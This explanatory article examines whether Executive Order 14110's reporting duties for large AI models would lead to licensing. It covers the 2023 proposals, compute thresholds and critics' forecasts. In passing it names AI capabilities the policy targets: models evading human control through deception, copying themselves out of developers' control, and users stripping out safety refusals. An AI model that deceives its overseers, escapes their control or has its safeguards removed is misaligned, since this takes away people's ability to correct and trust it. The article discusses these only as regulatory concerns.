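# Predictions that Executive Order 14110's reporting duties would lead to AI licensing

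## Reporting duties, licenses and the 2023 proposals to license AI developers

Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023, was his main directive to federal agencies on artificial intelligence. Among other things, it required developers of very large AI models to report to the US government, and it called for a rule requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who train such models. Neither measure let officials forbid the training or release of a model. Some critics nevertheless predicted that the reports would lead to licensing, a system in which a company needs the government's permission to train or release a model, and some supporters of stricter regulation hoped they were right. President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

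Whether the prediction came true depends a good deal on what counts as a license. In 2023, politicians and companies used "license", "registration" and "approval" loosely, sometimes in the same sentence, although the terms differ greatly in law.

### Five kinds of legal duty

| Duty | What the company must do | Can the government stop the activity? | Familiar example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Give the government information | No | A listed company files annual and quarterly financial reports |
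| Registration | Put its name or product on an official list | No, if listing is all the law demands | A Washington lobbyist registers with Congress |
| Preclearance | Submit a product for review before release | Yes, by withholding approval | A drug maker needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new medicine |
| Licensing | Get permission before carrying on an activity | Yes, by refusing or withdrawing the license | A power company needs a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to run a reactor |
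| Export licensing | Get permission before sending an item abroad or to a foreign person | Only the export; use at home stays free | A chip maker needs a Commerce Department license to ship its most advanced AI chips to China |

A rule creates a licensing regime for training or releasing AI models only if it makes the activity illegal without permission and lets the government refuse permission. Preclearance meets this test for release, because requiring approval for a product in effect requires a license for it. An export license requirement does not meet the test, because a company without a license can still train its model and sell it to Americans.

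The name of a requirement is a poor guide to what it demands. In the United States, most people who keep certain dangerous germs and toxins must "register" with the Federal Select Agent Program, but they must also pass security checks, follow handling rules and admit inspectors. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper with 24 authors from AI companies, universities and policy institutes, cites the program as a case where the state requires approval at the development stage. The paper also describes powers that resemble licensing but differ from it. The Securities and Exchange Commission can bar a person from serving as a director of a public company, yet nobody needs its permission to become one. A regulator that can punish or exclude a firm afterwards has considerable power over it, but the firm may lawfully operate until the regulator steps in.

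Much of the later argument depends on the fact that licensing regimes nearly always include reporting duties, but many companies must report without needing a license. Anderljung and colleagues observe that industries that work under licenses, such as aviation, banking and drug manufacturing, also tend to report regularly to the government. American listed companies, by contrast, have filed financial reports since the 1930s but don't need the Securities and Exchange Commission's permission to build cars or sell coffee.

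Just after Biden signed the order, the computer scientists Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani also separated licensing from reporting in *What the executive order means for openness in AI*. They sorted AI policy ideas into six categories, grouping licensing with legal liability and registration with reporting. By licensing they meant a rule that reserves the most advanced models for developers who hold a license, and they found no such requirement in the order.

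### How training compute is counted

A law that covers only the largest AI models needs a measure of size. The usual measure is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (additions and multiplications) that computers perform while training the model. This is different from the operations per second that chip makers advertise, which is a measure of speed.

The count follows from how training works. A model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Text reaches it in tokens, each a word or part of a word. To process one token, the computer does roughly one multiplication and one addition for every parameter, which makes two operations. It then works backward through the model to find out how each parameter should change, and this costs about twice as much again, or four operations. Hence the standard approximation:

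training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with one trillion parameters, trained on about 16.7 trillion tokens, takes 6 × 10^12 × 1.67 × 10^13 operations, or almost exactly 10^26. That number, a one followed by 26 zeros, became the order's general threshold. Half the parameters and twice the tokens give the same result. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens comes to about 6.3 × 10^24, a sixteenth of the threshold. (Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, and for those only the active parameters go into the formula.)

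A compute threshold appeals to lawmakers because a developer knows both numbers before training starts and can tell whether the law will apply. The finished model's abilities are harder to predict. But compute is only a rough proxy for danger. Anderljung and colleagues point out that better data or a cleverer training method can produce a stronger model from fewer operations, and they propose a compute threshold only as an initial way to find the models that matter.

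### What the 2023 proposals would have licensed

Months before the order, full licensing, in which the government could refuse or revoke permission, already had serious backers. On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Senator Lindsey Graham said that nobody can just go and build a nuclear power plant, and asked whether AI tools should need a license too. "Yes. We've been calling for this," Altman replied, according to the official transcript, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*. Altman also agreed when Graham described an agency that could take the license away and put a company out of business. When Senator John Kennedy asked for concrete rules, Altman first proposed a new agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". He also wanted models to pass tests before deployment,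 such as whether they can copy themselves out of the developer's control, and independent audits of the results.

Nine days later, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith (2023), endorsed Altman's call in *Governing AI* and proposed a new regulator to run the licensing system. Under his proposal, which was broader than Altman's, a developer would need one license to train a highly capable model and another to deploy it, and the operators of the datacenters behind such models would also need licenses. AI systems that control critical infrastructure, such as the electrical grid, could run only in licensed facilities.

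In July, Anderljung and colleagues distinguished between a license to deploy a model and a license to develop one. As with drug approval, a developer would get a deployment license by showing that its model meets a set of safety standards, and could then release it widely. They thought this might not be enough for models capable of large-scale harm, because thieves can steal a model before its release, companies use models internally and test them on outside workers long before launch, and a developer may never intend to release a model. A development license would cover those cases. To get one, a company might have to secure its model against theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks before each new training run. Their precedent was experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate even for test flights.

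The fourth proposal came from Congress. On September 8, 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, who led the subcommittee that had heard Altman, announced a framework for AI legislation. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, reproduces the text as *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023). The first of the framework's five paragraphs calls for a licensing regime under an independent oversight body. The license would apply to the developer, which would have to maintain programs for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and reporting of adverse incidents. The body could audit any company that sought a license. The senators did not specify whether training, release or both would be unlawful without a license. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal ready by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators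 Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023).

The proposals also covered very different sets of models. Altman told senators that the scheme was not meant for what models could do in 2023, and he wanted to leave room for startups, open-source developers and independent researchers. He said the "easiest" threshold would be an amount of compute, which might have to rise or fall over time, but he preferred one based on abilities, such as helping to create novel biological agents or manipulating people's beliefs. Smith similarly proposed starting with compute, as the best available option, and soon replacing it with a test of capabilities. Anderljung and colleagues thought that licensing the systems that existed then could burden developers out of proportion to the risk. Blumenthal and Hawley's framework was much broader. It covered "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models" and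 gave GPT-4, which was already on the market, as an example. It also covered models of any size for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, and it contained no compute threshold.

Others also suggested licensing or similar controls. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and AI critic who testified beside Altman, wanted an FDA-style safety review before a company offers a system to 100 million people, and an agency that could recall products afterwards. Anderljung and colleagues quote Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation research institute, in support of a licensing regime, and cite an April 2023 survey in which 70 percent of Americans supported government pre-approval of certain AI systems. The director of CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, told a House committee in June that the country might need a new agency to license AI software.

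### Where reporting fitted in

Three of these plans used reporting, in different ways. Smith's license would require developers to notify the regulator before a large training run. Datacenter operators would have to know their customers, as banks do, and might report any use of compute large enough to suggest such a run, so that the regulator could check whether the customer had a license. Blumenthal and Hawley likewise made registering information about models a license requirement.

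The order later included requirements similar to both of Smith's reporting ideas but left out the license. A reader who knew the Microsoft blueprint could reasonably see half of a licensing system in the order. But this similarity is weak evidence that licensing would follow, because a government may want the same information even if it doesn't plan to require licenses.

Anderljung and colleagues treated registration and reporting as a building block separate from licensing, meant to let regulators understand the technology before writing rules for it. They wrote that governments could consider improving regulators' view of the technology right away. Licensing would come later, if at all, and would be warranted only for the highest-risk activities, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate. Of all the 2023 proposals, this one comes closest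 to setting out a sequence from reporting to licensing. But licensing depends on those conditions, and the reports could just as well show that they had not been met.

### Objections and a change of mind

Licensing drew objections from the start. Christina Montgomery of IBM, the third witness at the May hearing, opposed a new agency and wanted existing regulators to enforce rules for particular uses of AI. When Graham pressed her, she conceded that some tools might need licenses. Marcus favored licensing but warned of regulatory capture, in which rules that only big companies can afford to follow keep small ones out. Blumenthal doubted that an agency without money and scientific staff could keep up with the companies. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* said Altman's plan was not "ready for prime time".

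Narayanan and colleagues raised the more basic objection that enforcing licenses would require increasingly harsh surveillance across the world, because the cost of training a model to a given level of ability keeps falling and more people can do it. This is a strong objection to any license meant to keep a fixed capability out of circulation permanently, but a weaker one to a license that covers only the newest and most expensive models, which is what Altman and Smith had asked for.

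The industry's support did not last. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". The blogger Zvi, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, attributed the reversal mainly to Altman's business interests and a changed mood in Washington. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Sam Altman Testifies At US Senate Hearing On AI Competitiveness*, reported that Smith also urged a hands-off approach at the hearing.

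### The voluntary commitments of July 2023

The White House began with voluntary commitments on AI safety, which it announced on July 21, 2023, from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) contains the full announcement. Of the eight commitments, those most relevant to licensing cover red-teaming, in which testers try to draw dangerous behavior out of a model; sharing information about risks with governments and other companies; and protecting unreleased model weights, the numbers needed to run a copy of a model. Commitments that referred to particular models applied only to those more powerful overall than GPT-4 and every other model then on the market. None of the commitments required the companies to seek anyone's permission or gave the government power to refuse it.

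The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), which contains the text of the commitments, describes them as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations" and calls for new laws, rules, oversight and enforcement. The companies intended to keep their commitments until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, likewise concluded in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that the first step had to lead to binding regulation. However, a binding duty to test a model or report on it is not a license, and the word "license" does not appear in the commitments.

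Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, joined the voluntary commitments on September 12. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the commitments "an important bridge to government action" and confirmed that officials were drafting an executive order.

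## What the order required of AI developers in October 2023

Biden signed the executive order seven weeks after the second group of companies joined the voluntary commitments. The order was about 20,000 words long by Narayanan and colleagues' count, and most of it did not concern reports from AI developers. Harris and Jaikaran (2024), in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, found instructions to more than 50 federal bodies on subjects including visas, privacy and the government's own use of AI. The argument about licensing concerns three short passages of the official text, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Section 3(k) defines the models at issue, section 4.2(a) sets out the required reports, and section 4.2(b) contains the thresholds for reporting.

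Section 4.2(a) directed the secretary of commerce to require the reports within 90 days, by January 28, 2024. Developers did not have to send anything when Biden signed the order, because Commerce first had to require the reports. The order cites the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial supply for national defense, as authority for the requirement.

### Which models the order covered

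The reports concerned "dual-use foundation models", and section 3(k) gives five conditions for being one:

- The model learned from broad data.
- It generally uses self-supervision, which means that it learns by predicting parts of the data itself, such as the next word, without human labels.
- It has at least tens of billions of parameters.
- It is useful across a wide range of contexts.
- It performs very well, or someone could easily modify it to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

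The definition gives three examples of such tasks: making it substantially easier for non-experts to design or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automatically finding and exploiting software flaws for powerful cyberattacks; and evading human control through deception. The list begins with "such as", so other dangerous abilities could count too.

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests did not take it outside the definition, because Section 3(k) expressly includes models with safeguards against misuse. *Decoding the White House AI Executive Order’s Achievements*, from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), points out a practical reason for including them: researchers had already shown that users can remove such safeguards quite easily. The definition leaves out specialized systems, however dangerous. Marcus's *First take on the White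 House Executive Order on AI* relays a complaint from the engineer Missy Cummings that many AI products, probably including most driverless cars until recently, don't rely much on foundation models.

The fifth condition, which depends on a model's abilities, is the hardest to apply. *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far* (Henshall, 2023) reports that Paul Scharre of CNAS said experts did not know how to define the models dangerous enough to qualify. The order therefore used compute until Commerce came up with a better criterion.

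### What they had to report

| Subject | What the government would receive |
|---|---|
| Training | Any ongoing or planned work to train, develop or produce a covered model, and the physical and cybersecurity measures that protect the training process from sophisticated attackers |
| Model weights | Who owns the weights, who possesses them, and how the company protects them |
| Safety tests | Results of red-team tests, and the steps the company has taken to meet safety objectives |
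| Computing clusters | The existence and location of each large cluster, and its total computing power |

The duties to report on training, weights and tests applied to companies that were developing a potential dual-use foundation model or "demonstrating an intent" to develop one. These duties applied "on an ongoing basis", so a company had to disclose plans as well as finished models. The duty to report large clusters applied more widely, to any company, individual or other organization that acquired, developed or possessed one, even if the owner only rented the machines out.

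The order required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, to write guidance for the safety tests by July 26, 2024. Until then, a company had to report the results of any red-team testing it had conducted on four subjects: help with biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and the model's ability to copy or spread itself.

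Understanding AI's *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained* said that companies had to run those tests. The interim wording doesn't support this, because a company that had run no tests had no results to send. The wording for the period after NIST's guidance is less clear. It required companies to report a model's performance "in relevant AI red-team testing", which may imply that they had to run the tests. Even if testing was required, the order set no passing score.

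The duty to report on model weights raised similar doubts, although section 4.2 does not ban publishing them. Stanford HAI read the duty as an implicit caution against releasing the weights of large models, and Understanding AI said it was unclear whether developers could still publish them. A company that posted its weights online could report that it had done so, and the order left policy on open-weight models to a separate inquiry.

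The reports also omitted much of what transparency advocates wanted. Developers did not have to publish details of their training data or the size of their models, as Axios (2023) noted.

### The interim thresholds

Section 4.2(b) set three thresholds, to apply until Commerce defined its own technical conditions:

- For models in general, training that used more than 10^26 operations.
- For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the sequences of DNA or proteins, more than 10^23 operations.
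- For computing clusters, a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI, in machines that stand in a single datacenter and connect through a network faster than 100 gigabits per second.

The first two thresholds are total numbers of operations, and the third is a speed. CIO Dive, a trade publication, mistakenly gave the general threshold as 10^26 operations per second, which is a million times the order's speed threshold for computing clusters. The order counted operations on both whole numbers and floating-point numbers (the computer's version of decimals), so a developer could not avoid the threshold by changing the kind of arithmetic.

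No model on the market was above the 10^26 threshold. Stanford HAI cited an estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4, about a fifth of the threshold. The law firm Morrison Foerster wrote in *The AI Executive Order* that GPT-4's predecessor, GPT-3, had taken 3.14 × 10^23, around 318 times less than the threshold. Scharre, who attended a briefing before the signing, told Henshall that an official had said the threshold was meant to exclude current models and probably cover the next generation. Henshall also reported an estimate by the research group Epoch that the compute used to train leading models had doubled every six months for a decade. At that rate, a fivefold gap would close in about 14 months.

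The order does not explain why the threshold is 10^26. Stanford HAI noted that the same number appears in the white paper by Anderljung and colleagues, but questioned the use of compute as a measure. It argued that AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, and systems that discover toxic chemicals could do much greater harm with far less compute.

The lower threshold for biology answers part of that objection, and at least one model had already crossed it. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* lists xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein model with 100 billion parameters, at six times the biological threshold. But it is doubtful that such a model fits the definition in section 3(k), since it learns from one narrow kind of data and has a narrow range of uses. Morrison Foerster noticed that the thresholds don't mention dual-use foundation models, and suggested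 that any model above a threshold probably counts as one automatically. The order doesn't say whether this reading is correct, but it would explain the biological threshold, which otherwise would cover very little.

### How long 10^26 operations take

A cluster exactly at the order's threshold, running at its theoretical maximum, would reach the general model threshold in less than two weeks:

10^26 operations ÷ 10^20 operations per second = 10^6 seconds ≈ 11.6 days

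Real training runs are slower, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. If the cluster runs at 40 percent of its maximum speed, training takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

The number of chips needed to reach 10^20 operations per second depends on the speed assumed for each chip. NVIDIA (2024) lists the faster version of the H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, at about 2 × 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision, a common number format for training. At that speed, it would take 50,000 chips, which is Morrison Foerster's estimate. But NVIDIA's figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips multiplications by zero, and the speed halves without it. Developers generally train large language models without sparsity, so 100,000 chips is more realistic. At 700 watts each, those chips alone would draw 70 megawatts.

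The order does not specify a number format either. The H100 is twice as fast at 8-bit precision. If sparsity is also counted, 25,000 chips would reach 10^20 operations per second. An owner of 30,000 chips could not have told from the order alone whether to report them.

A developer could also train a reportable model on a cluster too small to report. 25,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their maximum 16-bit rate (without sparsity) would perform 10^26 operations in about 116 days. For a biological model, 1,000 H100s running at the same rate would reach 10^23 operations in about three days.

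### Commerce's power to change the thresholds

Fears that the duty would expand were based on one sentence in section 4.2(b). It directs the secretary of commerce to define "and thereafter update as needed on a regular basis" the technical conditions for the models and clusters subject to reporting. The order requires the secretary to consult the secretaries of state, defense and energy and the director of national intelligence, but not to get their consent or a vote in Congress. The order sets no minimum for the new thresholds, so Commerce could raise them, lower them or replace compute with another measure. Lowering the threshold for models to 10^25 operations, for example, would have covered GPT-4.

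The duty could also come to cover more models without any decision by Commerce. Understanding AI pointed out that 10^26 operations might not be a high bar in five or ten years if computing power kept growing. It added that officials could fairly easily extend the rules to more models once the legal framework existed and had survived in court. Zvi, who was broadly sympathetic to the order, agreed in *On the Executive Order* that one could reasonably worry about regulation ratcheting up over the long term.

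There were good technical reasons, however, for letting the government change the threshold, because with a fixed one it would soon be collecting reports on the wrong models. Understanding AI thought it sensible to refine the threshold over time, since training methods might improve. Developers might also adapt to a fixed number. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told Henshall that companies might aim for similar performance with less compute, especially if reporting threatened their trade secrets. Morrison Foerster expected some to build models and clusters just below the thresholds, as NVIDIA had done with chips when the government restricted exports to China.

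Commerce could use this power to change which models and clusters were "subject to the reporting requirements", but not to make developers ask for permission. If it had lowered the threshold a thousandfold, many more companies would have had to report, and all of them could still have trained and released their models. The text therefore supports the fear of wider reporting, but licensing would have required another source of legal power.

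### What officials could do with a report

Section 4.2(a) and (b) did not prohibit a company from releasing a model that its own tests had found dangerous. For example, a company might train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, and its testers might find that the model gave novices substantial help in making a pathogen. If the company sent Commerce the results and described its safeguards, it could release the model the next morning without violating either subsection. It did not have to wait for a reply, and officials had no procedure for approving or rejecting the model.

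Marcus reached the same conclusion from the White House's summary, before seeing the order. He said a company whose product posed clear risks would "still be free to release it", as long as it told the government about them. He supported an FDA-style approval process, so he considered this a serious weakness.

Section 4.2(a) and (b) also give officials no power to halt a training run, delay a release or recall a model, and set no penalty for failing to report. Morrison Foerster cited a White House spokesperson telling MIT Technology Review that the mandate would be "enforceable", but any punishment would have had to come from another law, such as the Defense Production Act. CSIS, in *The Biden Administration's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, treated enforcement as an open question. Section 13 preserves any authority federal agencies already had under other laws, so the order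 did not rule out intervention on other legal grounds.

The order therefore created a reporting duty rather than a licensing requirement, since neither training nor releasing a model needed permission that the government could refuse. The reports would have given the government something like a register of the largest models. Narayanan and colleagues called it a "registry", but a company could start work without being on it.

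Some descriptions from that week made the duty sound more like preclearance. The White House's *President Biden Issues Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the summary that Marcus had read, said the measures would ensure that AI systems were safe "before companies make them public". Scientific American wrote that developers must share safety data before releasing large models. The order contains a general principle about reducing risks before systems go into use, but section 4.2 does not tie reports to a release date. Even a requirement to report before release would not have amounted to preclearance unless officials could also block the release.

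A separate provision required the Department of Homeland Security to report to the president by April 27, 2024 on AI models that might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Harris and Jaikaran note that this report had to include recommendations for regulating or overseeing such models. The recommendations could have included licensing, though the order did not require that.

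### How neutral readers described it

Axios reported on November 1 that licensing for the most advanced models was among the ideas from that year's debate that Biden had left out of the order. It added that it was unclear what the government could do, if anything, about test results it disliked. Stanford HAI thought that Congress would have to act before there could be new forms of licensing beyond national security. It described the order as a first step and said it was hard to see where the order would lead.

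Officials were not entirely consistent about their intentions. One told reporters that the White House had not considered removing systems already open to the public, according to CIO Dive. But Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said on CNBC that companies would have to disclose their safety precautions "and to allow us to judge whether that's enough". Henshall quoted her and noted that the order did not say what would happen if the precautions were not enough.

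The experts Henshall interviewed disagreed about what would happen if a company reported that its model had failed its safety tests. Helen Toner of CSET called this "totally unclear" and saw the order as leaving the next step to Congress. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, expected the government to use the Defense Production Act to block the model's deployment or even order the company to delete it. Charles Blanchard, a former general counsel of the Air Force, thought that using the act in this way "would be a stretch" and might end up in court.

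## Who predicted that licensing would follow, and by what route

The experts Henshall interviewed disagreed about what officials might do with one bad report. Other commentators considered what rules might come after reporting. Between October 2023 and the end of 2024, many of them predicted more regulation of AI developers, but few explicitly predicted licensing, and several of the best-known critics never mentioned it.

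### Andrew Ng on reporting and licensing

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google Brain and the education company Coursera, came closest to predicting this. In an interview from the week of the signing, reported in SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023), he called proposals to license AI a "massively, colossally dumb idea" that would crush innovation. He accused large companies of spreading fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI. His quoted remarks are about licensing proposals in general and don't mention the order.

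A second statement links reporting with licensing. Le (2024), in *The Stifling Potential of Biden's Executive Order on AI*, quotes Ng as "quite concerned" about reporting requirements for models over a certain size. Ng also worried that overhyped dangers would lead to "reporting and licensing requirements that crush open source and stifle innovation". Le's footnote for the quotation leads to a White House fact sheet, an unlikely source, so the original is hard to trace. Ng's sentence presents both requirements as results of exaggerated fear, though critics of the order could easily read it as a forecast that one would turn into the other.

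Ng's fullest reaction appears in Zvi's collection of responses, *Reactions to the Executive Order* (2023). Ng wrote that the order "isn't currently stifling startups and open source", but that "it seems to be a step in that direction". He reasoned that computing keeps getting cheaper, so small companies without compliance departments will eventually cross a fixed threshold, and that governments' reporting requirements tend to become more burdensome with time. These are reasons to expect wider and heavier reporting, but they don't explain how a reporting duty would lead to a licensing requirement.

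Andrew Ng again paired licensing with reporting requirements in his *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, submitted for the forum he attended on December 6, 2023. He wrote that large companies had an incentive to hype fear to create regulations, "for example requiring licensing or mandating burdensome reporting requirements", that would "pull up the ladder" behind them. He compared measuring an AI model's risk by its training compute to measuring a motor's risk by its horsepower, since either a strong or a weak motor can go into a dangerous medical device. He did not object to reporting itself, but wanted it to depend on how many people a product reaches, and he asked Congress to mandate transparency from companies with very large audiences.

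Ng's newsletter and letters from the same weeks vary in tone. *The Batch*, published by his company DeepLearning.AI, said in *White House Moves to Regulate AI* that the order "prepares the way for national legislation" and looked forward to legislation that limits risks without hampering innovation. By mid-November, in *Keep Open Source Free!* (2023), Ng was complaining about the time he spent persuading governments "not to outlaw, or make impractical" the release of advanced open-source AI. The letter expresses a fear of prohibition but doesn't mention licensing.

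Together, these statements describe a common cause, with incumbents stoking fear that leads to reporting duties, licenses or both. The suspicion that big companies still wanted licenses had some basis. When a reporter asked Microsoft about the critics a week after the signing, its spokesperson pointed to Brad Smith's congressional testimony in favor of licensing by an independent government body, according to the Press Herald. But if lobbying drives both measures, blocking the reports would do little to stop the licenses, and the arrival of licenses would not prove that the reports had led to them.

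### Permission slips and back doors

Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, responded on the day of the signing in the institute's *White House Executive Order Threatens to Put AI in a Regulatory Cage*. He warned that the country could burden innovators with "many layers of bureaucratic permission slips" that they would need before launching anything new. His prediction includes licensing in substance, because companies would need permission before launch, but he uses the word "licensing" only in a list of controls that other people had called for.

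Thierer, though, focused mainly on routes other than the reports. He thought the order would let agencies "gradually convert" voluntary guidance, such as NIST's framework for managing AI risks, into "a sort of back-door regulatory regime", and that inaction in Congress would make this easier. He also warned that the Federal Trade Commission could be positioning itself as the country's de facto AI regulator, and that agencies might use their purchasing power to influence how suppliers build AI. Testifying to a House subcommittee in March 2024, he said that parts of the order, namely its language on algorithmic discrimination and its encouragement of the Federal Trade Commission, "open the door to a new regulatory regime for AI" without express authority from Congress. His complaint about the reporting duty was instead that it turned a law for encouraging production into a tool for curtailing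 innovation.

NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, criticized the order in *Biden Releases AI Red Tape Wishlist in New Executive Order*. Its general counsel, Carl Szabo, called the order "a back-door regulatory scheme for the wider economy" and an excuse to expand the president's power. He added that any investment in AI was now at risk of "being shut down at the whims of government bureaucrats". The statement does not mention licensing, but a power to shut down a product would be at least as strong as a power to refuse a license. NetChoice did not say which provision gave the government that power, and section 4.2 of the order does not.

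### A possible stepping stone

Narayanan and colleagues, who were fairly pleased with the order and welcomed the absence of licensing, linked the reports to licensing most clearly. They wrote that the registry "might be a stepping stone for licensing or liability requirements", but added that the government might use it for purposes more compatible with openness, such as defending the likely targets of AI misuse. They did not estimate which was likelier, and they did not think the registry would put an end to open models. Like Morrison Foerster, they expected developers to stay just under the threshold if reporting proved burdensome, which might split the field into two tiers.

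Brian Chau, whose reaction Zvi collected, thought the only tangible thing in the order was "a de-facto registry of models and datacenters". He was less concerned about the compute threshold than about "everything else the biden admin will use the registry for". Agustin Lebron described the reporting duty as "just a requirement to register, for now". Neither said what would come later.

### Fixed thresholds and incumbents' advantage

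A larger group of critics objected to the order for reasons that had little to do with licensing. Steven Sinofsky, a former head of Microsoft's Windows division, wrote in *Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk* (2023) that every hard-coded limit was a mistake, since engineers would work around it and technology would outgrow it. He imagined a 1970s government that let only IBM build large databases. Everyone else would have had to stay below a size limit or follow rules, written with IBM's help, that were so burdensome no small company could compete.

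Sinofsky expected more regulation to follow. He argued that skilled officials turn phrases such as "safe and secure" into "springboards for further regulations". He also called it a "safe bet" that by the order's deadlines of 100, 180 or 270 days the White House would have "a slew of recommendations to curtail the use of AI tools". Those recommendations could have taken many forms, and his essay does not mention licensing AI developers.

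Engine, an advocacy group for startups, gave a calmer account of the same problem. Engine's *What’s in the AI executive order* conceded that the thresholds did not "come anywhere near directly impacting startups". It expected them to reach more companies as computing improved, as had happened with Cold War export controls on computer processors. Commerce could revise the thresholds, but in Engine's view government moves slowly and usually expands the scope of its rules. Engine also worried that reporting duties would help cement the position of the largest firms. Licensing of AI developers does not come up. (The post does discuss licenses, but for copyrighted training data.)

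In early November the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz sent Biden an open letter, also signed by the heads of the AI companies Replit and Mistral and the e-commerce company Shopify. Fenwick's *Key Provisions and Impacts of Biden's Executive Order on AI Regulation* quotes its request for "a balanced approach that fosters innovation and prevents market consolidation". Le adds that industry leaders thought the term "dual-use foundation model" was so broad that small companies would face unduly burdensome reporting. These accounts present the letter as being about competition and open source, not licensing. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, told the Press Herald that reporting to the government would probably make new technology harder and more expensive to develop.

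Three months later, the firm's co-founder Ben Horowitz was blunter, calling parts of the order "stunningly obviously regulatory capture", including its approach to open-source software, in Axios' *AI startups and academics get louder in DC* (2024). An accusation of capture is not a prediction of licensing. The two often go together because a license is an effective way to keep competitors out, but a company can also gain from a reporting duty that costs its smaller rivals proportionally more.

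Wolfe (2023), in *Safety First*, reproduced a more sweeping post by Paul Graham, co-founder of the startup incubator Y Combinator, which said the country was "heading toward the government regulating private individuals' computing at an exponential rate". The post resembles Ng's argument about cheaper computing. Taken literally, it predicts that regulation would reach individuals over time without anyone making a new decision.

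### Supporters who hoped the critics were right

People who favored stricter rules also saw the order as a beginning. Marcus, who wanted an approval process, closed his first comment with "Let's make sure we get all the way over the goal line." O'Reilly's *Preliminary Thoughts on the White House Executive Order on AI* called a robust disclosure regime "a necessary precursor to effective regulation", but did not say that this regulation would be licensing. O'Reilly became far less positive when he found that the full text required less disclosure than the White House summary had suggested.

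Zvi agreed with the order's critics that its reporting duties might lead to licensing, but he also answered those critics at length. He wrote that many of them were treating requests for government reports and "some very mild reporting requirements" on a few giant corporations as if they would ruin computing. He had read the whole order and found almost nothing but calls for reports. He joked that a developer could comply by stating the number of operations, the datacenter and the standard tests it had run.

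Zvi nevertheless took the worry about what came next seriously, calling the slippery-slope argument "usually valid" and "the correct reason to be worried about the Executive Order". He agreed with Graham that the order was partly "a move to lay groundwork for regulating computing power", and approved of it for that reason. When one critic described a "compliance regime" for large models, he replied that it consisted of filing a report, and added, "But I certainly hope it leads to this!" Within a few years he wanted the law to treat capable models as dangerous until proven safe, which is the principle behind preclearance. A critic could fairly cite this as evidence that influential supporters wanted more than reports, but it is weaker evidence about the officials who would have had to impose further requirements.

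Others saw little sign that the order would lead to licensing. Platformer's *Biden seeks to rein in AI* concluded that the order created more paperwork for developers "but it doesn't really create any hurdles", and that the industry was being regulated largely on its own terms.

### Marc Andreessen's account of the White House meetings

In December 2024, Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, told the journalist Bari Weiss on her podcast that Biden administration officials had advised him not to fund AI startups when they met in Washington that spring. He said the officials expected two or three large companies to run the field in close cooperation with the government, which would protect them from competition and control what they did. He also said the meetings helped persuade him to support Trump.

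If the officials meant what Andreessen reported, they had in mind something stricter than the licenses Altman and Smith had proposed, because new companies could not have entered the field at all. But the account is his own recollection of private conversations, told after an election in which he had backed the winner. It also fits poorly with the administration's published policy. As Narayanan and colleagues noted, the order told agencies to promote competition in AI and listed dominant firms' treatment of their rivals among the risks. Andreessen's story is therefore some evidence of what certain officials may have wanted, but weak evidence that they meant to use the reports to get it.

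### What a slippery-slope argument has to show

Most of these predictions skip the steps between reporting and licensing. The law professor Eugene Volokh described steps of this kind in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003). He uses "slippery slope" for cases in which decision A, which a person may find attractive, materially raises the chance that others will later bring about decision B, which that person opposes. Here A is the reporting duty and B is licensing.

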